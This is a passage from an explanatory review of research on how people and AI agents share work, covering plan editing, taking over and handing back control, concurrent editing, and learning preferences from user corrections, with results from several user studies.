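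People can't easily foresee every choice, so they also need to change the plan once they have seen some results. *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that puts the plan inside a researcher's own document. The researcher assigns each step to themselves or to the agent, then runs the steps one at a time or all together. The agent waits when it reaches a step assigned to the researcher.

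The researcher can also edit the result of a step, for example by removing irrelevant papers and adding ones the agent missed. The agent then reruns the later steps with the new list. If the researcher changes a step so much that the rest of the plan no longer makes sense, the software replaces the later steps.

Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat panel for about 25 minutes each, working on questions from their own projects. Both ran on the same GPT-4o agent. The ratings are medians out of 5:

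| | Chat panel | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to steer towards something helpful | 3 | 4 |
| Ease of use | 4.5 | 4 |
| General usefulness | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Only the difference in steering was statistically significant. With Cocoa, people spent 15 per cent of the session correcting results or doing their own steps, compared with 3 per cent asking the chat panel for similar corrections. They spent less time just reading output (34 per cent, compared with 54). They left most of the agent's steps unchanged, editing 28 of the 86. Feng and colleagues didn't measure whether the research was more accurate.

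In the lab, most people gave every step to the agent, some because they were curious about what it could do and others because they were short of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as reading papers closely and developing arguments. One person often kept the last step because it involved the project's main new idea, and they didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before. A short lab study may therefore underestimate how much of the work people want to do themselves.

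### Simulated and real partners

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require searching the web, reading files and running code. Another language model played the user and could comment on the plan, help when the agent asked, and answer the question if the agent didn't answer it.

| | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
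|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, using GPT-4o | 30.3% | – |
| With a simulated user running on a stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a simulated user that had notes on each question | 51.9% | 10% |

People working without an agent score 92 per cent on GAIA. Mozannar and colleagues regard the gains as a lower bound on the value of human help, because real people can step in without being asked, but there are reasons to doubt that conclusion.

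The notes included a plan written by a person, which often contained the answer. The researchers told the simulated user not to reveal the answer, but it did so in 6 per cent of the tasks in which the agent gave the final answer. In another 18 per cent of tasks, the simulated user gave the final answer itself. Some of the 22-point gain may therefore have come from the simulated user already having the answer. Magentic-UI running alone on o4-mini scored 42.5 per cent on a separate set of GAIA questions, so upgrading the agent might have helped about as much as adding the stronger simulated user.

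The twelve people who tried Magentic-UI mostly edited plans to add their own preferences, and many found that the agent followed the plan faithfully. It followed changes made during the run less reliably, and one person complained that it had "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Another was lenient about plans because they didn't yet know what the system could do. Four wanted to change a completed step and run the task again from there, as Cocoa allows. Real people can volunteer information that a simulated user would give only when asked, but they can also overlook a mistake or not know the right answer.

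*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) used both kinds of partner. The person and the agent shared a workspace, where either could act or send a message at any time. The pairs worked on travel plans, reviews of related research and analyses of data tables.

Agents working with simulated partners were often less likely to finish within the limit of 30 steps, but the work they finished tended to score higher. GPT-4o alone finished 87 per cent of its travel plans, and those plans scored an average of 0.59 out of 1. The best version with a partner finished 74 per cent, with an average score of 0.67. If unfinished plans count as zero, GPT-4o did slightly better alone (0.52, compared with 0.49), but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with a partner (0.64, compared with 0.57).

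Sessions with real users always produced a finished result, because the users made sure of it. In 150 sessions with 99 people, users preferred the joint result to the autonomous agent's in 86 per cent of cases for travel plans, 74 per cent for data analysis and 66 per cent for research reviews. The autonomous agent worked only from the opening request, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of users saying more about what they want. Shao and colleagues also found communication failures in 65 per cent of the real sessions, such as an agent not indicating that it had finished a task. These results are for 2024 models, and newer ones may communicate better and need less help.

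### Taking over and handing back

Sometimes doing a step is quicker than explaining it. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension in which the agent highlights its next action and waits up to five seconds before carrying it out. The person can pause it, do a few steps by hand and press "resume". Magentic-UI also lets people take over the agent's browser and hand it back, for instance to pass a test meant to keep out bots.

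The agent needs a record of what the person did while they had control. If the organiser corrects the date in a booking form and hands back control, an agent that still has the 12th in its plan might change the date back. CowPilot records the person's clicks and typing, uses a language model to remove irrelevant actions, and adds the rest to the agent's history. Magentic-UI asks the person to tell the agent about any changes, which is simpler, but the person can easily forget to do it.

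The agent can also start the handover. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use professional software, includes a tool that lets the agent ask an expert to perform a particular action. In another mode, the expert takes over when they see a serious error or an action that might be irreversible.

Ou and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 web tasks, with three of the researchers as the users:

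| | Tasks completed | Agent's steps | Person's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Person with Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |

People working with GPT-4o did much better than the agent alone, but they beat people working alone by fewer than two of the 27 tasks. The step counts also leave out the effort of watching the agent's steps. With the weaker model, people completed fewer tasks than they did alone, perhaps because they had to recover from its mistakes. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but people could still do worse with a newer agent than alone if the task is too hard for it.

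*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) is a larger follow-up study of how people share control. Twenty people each used CowPilot for 20 tasks, half of which they chose themselves. They stepped in to correct errors, add preferences and handle awkward pages. They fell into four groups: some rarely intervened, some took over late and finished the task themselves, some alternated with the agent throughout, and some made short, early corrections and then handed control back.

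Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a person would step in, so that the agent could ask at those moments. The best model was correct on 85.3 per cent of steps. Always predicting "no intervention" would have scored the same, because people intervened in only about one step in seven. Unlike that rule, the trained model identified some of the interventions, but it is far from a reliable guide to when to ask.

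Users rated the agent with this feature 37 per cent higher on average than the old version. However, the original group rated the old version, and 12 of the 16 people who rated the new one weren't in that group. The two groups may have had different tastes, and the ratings don't show whether more tasks succeeded.

### Changing one part and keeping the rest

When a person and an agent edit the same draft, the software has to track who changed what. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) watched ten professional designers use an agent that built web pages step by step in Figma, a design program. The agent couldn't distinguish the designers' edits from its own work and sometimes reversed them. Designers who experienced this avoided editing while the agent was running.

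The next version, CLEO, records whether each change came from the person or the agent. It gives priority to the person's edits and revises its plan only if an edit conflicts with the plan or suggests a new direction. Twelve designers used it for 255 stretches of agent work:

| What designers did while the agent worked | Share of stretches |
|---|---|
| Watched | 70% |
| Left it alone to do something else | 69% |
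| Worked on the design themselves | 34% |
| Gave it an instruction or a new task | 27% |
| Stopped it | 7% |

Designers often did several of these in one stretch. When they worked on the design themselves, the response they wanted from the agent depended on what they were doing. They wanted it to follow their example when they adjusted the spacing of one element to show what they meant, but to leave the copy alone when they duplicated a half-finished section to experiment with it. Some took over a part that the agent hadn't started, so the agent needed to drop that part from its plan. The study shows how people took part but not whether the pages improved, because Son and colleagues didn't compare CLEO with the earlier version on the same tasks or rate the finished designs.

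People seem to like being able to work at the same time as the agent. Shao and colleagues had professional travel planners and data analysts try their system with and without a rule that the person and agent take turns, and 70 per cent preferred it without the rule. The travel plans scored about the same either way (0.84 without the rule, 0.81 with it).

To change one part of a text safely, the software should replace only that part, not just ask the model to leave the rest alone. Suppose an organiser wants a friendlier opening for an emailed invitation. If the model rewrites the whole email, it may also alter the time or drop the line about allergies. The software can instead give the model the full email as context but replace only the sentence the organiser selected, so the rest can't change by accident.

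Sometimes the rest does need to change. If the organiser moves the dinner to the 19th, a later line that says "see you next week" may be wrong. The agent should mark that line and suggest a new version, which the organiser can accept or reject. Cocoa instead runs the later steps again. This keeps the work consistent, but replanning can replace steps whose results people still want. Some of Feng and colleagues' participants asked to keep the old steps for reference.

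### When people make correct work worse

The clearest evidence against involving people by default comes from He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They gave 248 people six everyday tasks and an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5. Some people could edit the assistant's plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. All the actions were simulated. Half of the plans were correct at the start. These are the shares of tasks with a correct outcome:

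| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set an alarm | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | Half flawed | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involving people made no significant difference overall, but it helped when there was an error they could fix. The currency plan combined two exchanges into one step, so the assistant always missed one unless someone split the step. For the trip, the plan was fine but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so people helped by controlling its actions but not by editing the plan.

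On average, though, people made all three correct plans worse. They lowered the alarm plan's quality from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8, and the alarm was then wrong more often. Some of this may be due to the unusual format, in which each main step had to produce exactly one action. The tasks also weren't the participants' own, and GPT-3.5 is now very old. But a better model doesn't remove the problem, because people have more chances to spoil a correct plan when the agent produces more of them.

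People were also poor at judging plans. Among those who couldn't edit, 3 to 21 per cent recognised that they shouldn't trust a flawed plan, depending on the plan. One participant who could edit wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Across all six tasks, every group was right about half the time when judging whether to trust the plan. Involvement increased people's mental workload and made them less confident, without improving their judgement.

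In the study, people could not return to the plan once the actions began, so anyone who then discovered a missing step could not add it. He and colleagues suggest letting people revise the plan and actions together, as Cocoa does. They also suggest having the assistant simulate the whole task first, so that people can see what the plan would do before deciding whether to change it. That should help with the currency exchange, because a preview showing one transaction instead of two is easier to question than a badly divided step.

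### Why people accept what they can adjust

People may welcome control even when it doesn't improve the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied people choosing between an algorithm's forecasts and their own. People were less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but they accepted an imperfect one more readily if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. He et al. cite this work to explain why users want control over an assistant that sometimes makes mistakes.

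Accepting a forecast and improving it are different things. Let *e* be the amount by which the algorithm's forecast falls short of the truth, and *d* the amount a person adds to it. The adjusted forecast has an error of *e* − *d*, so adjustments reduce the average squared error only when

average of *d*² < 2 × average of *ed*.

People improve forecasts only if they adjust them in the right direction often enough, and not by too much. Someone who adjusts at random will make the forecasts worse, although they may feel happier about using them.

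Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts can still be worthwhile. Suppose the algorithm is off by 10 points on average and people forecasting alone are off by 15. If people can change its forecasts by at most 2 points, the average error can't exceed 12. Even if every adjustment makes the forecast worse, people do better than if they had rejected the algorithm and forecast alone.

An agent's plan has no such limit, because changing one word can send the invitations out for the wrong day. Designers therefore shouldn't treat a high acceptance rate for edited plans as evidence that the plans are right. The software can accept changes to matters of taste but should check changes to facts, as with notes to a research agent.

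### Does taking part help people catch errors?

Some evidence suggests that watching an agent work helps people notice gaps in their own instructions. In Son and colleagues' first study, four of the ten designers realised while watching the agent that they had been unclear. Guo and colleagues' participants described asking for toothpaste and only remembering that they cared about the brand when the agent picked the wrong one. People rarely find omissions like these by rereading their own work.

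But these are self-reports from people who were watching the agent rather than doing its work. Kessel and Wickens's tracking experiments are better evidence that doing a job teaches people how it can go wrong, although the faults came from a computer. In the study by He and colleagues, which comes closest to testing the idea with an AI agent, taking part didn't make people better judges of the plan or the result. The tasks were short and other people had written them, so participants had little chance to develop the knowledge the hypothesis depends on.

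A direct test would have people plan part of a real task and leave the rest to an agent. Researchers would record the errors each made, then ask the person and a newcomer to look for them. If taking part helps, the person should find more of the agent's errors than the newcomer does, though they might find fewer of their own planning errors. Researchers could also measure whether people become less critical of a plan after editing it, since they may start to see it as their own.

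### Learning from edits

An agent that learns from corrections can save people from repeating them. Magentic-UI does this for whole tasks. After a task, a language model can turn the record of the run, including the user's messages, into a reusable plan. Users can inspect and edit saved plans, run them again, or attach one to a new request. If they switch on automatic retrieval, the agent looks for a relevant plan itself. The user study didn't test saved plans, which don't cover personal preferences.

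The danger is that the agent will treat a one-off choice as a rule. If the organiser replaces an Italian restaurant with a Thai one, they may prefer Thai food, or a guest may have eaten Italian the night before. Let *π* be the initial chance that the preference is lasting, *a* the chance that someone with the preference makes this edit on a given occasion, and *b* the chance that someone without it does so for another reason. After *k* such edits, the chance that the preference is lasting is

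*πaᵏ* / (*πaᵏ* + (1 − *π*)*bᵏ*).

With invented values of 20 per cent for *π*, 90 per cent for *a* and 20 per cent for *b*:

| Times the organiser has made the edit | Chance that the preference is lasting |
|---|---|
| Once | 53% |
| Twice | 84% |
| Three times | 96% |

After one edit, the agent would be almost as likely to be wrong as right. The calculation also assumes that the edits have separate causes, so three changes to one dinner, all for the same guest, count as one piece of evidence.

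Guo and colleagues had too few examples when they tailored their predictions to different groups of users. Their data for the people who took over late contained only 11 steps with an intervention, and a model trained on that data predicted those people's behaviour less well than a model trained on another group that intervened more often. Even a preference learned from plenty of data can go out of date, since the researchers in Balepur and colleagues' study changed their choices over five months.

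When a correction might apply again, the agent can avoid much of the guesswork by asking "Just this dinner, or team dinners in general?" The two answers match Herrmann's distinction between an intervention and a reconfiguration, and only a reconfiguration should change later tasks. The question is also an interruption, so the agent should wait to ask until the dinner is arranged, and by default it should change nothing else.

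Each saved preference should include its scope and the edit it came from, such as "Thai food for team dinners, from your change on the 5th". When the agent uses a preference, it should list that preference with its other assumptions. If the organiser then removes it, the software should ask whether to forget the preference or only ignore it this time, because the removal could also be a one-off.
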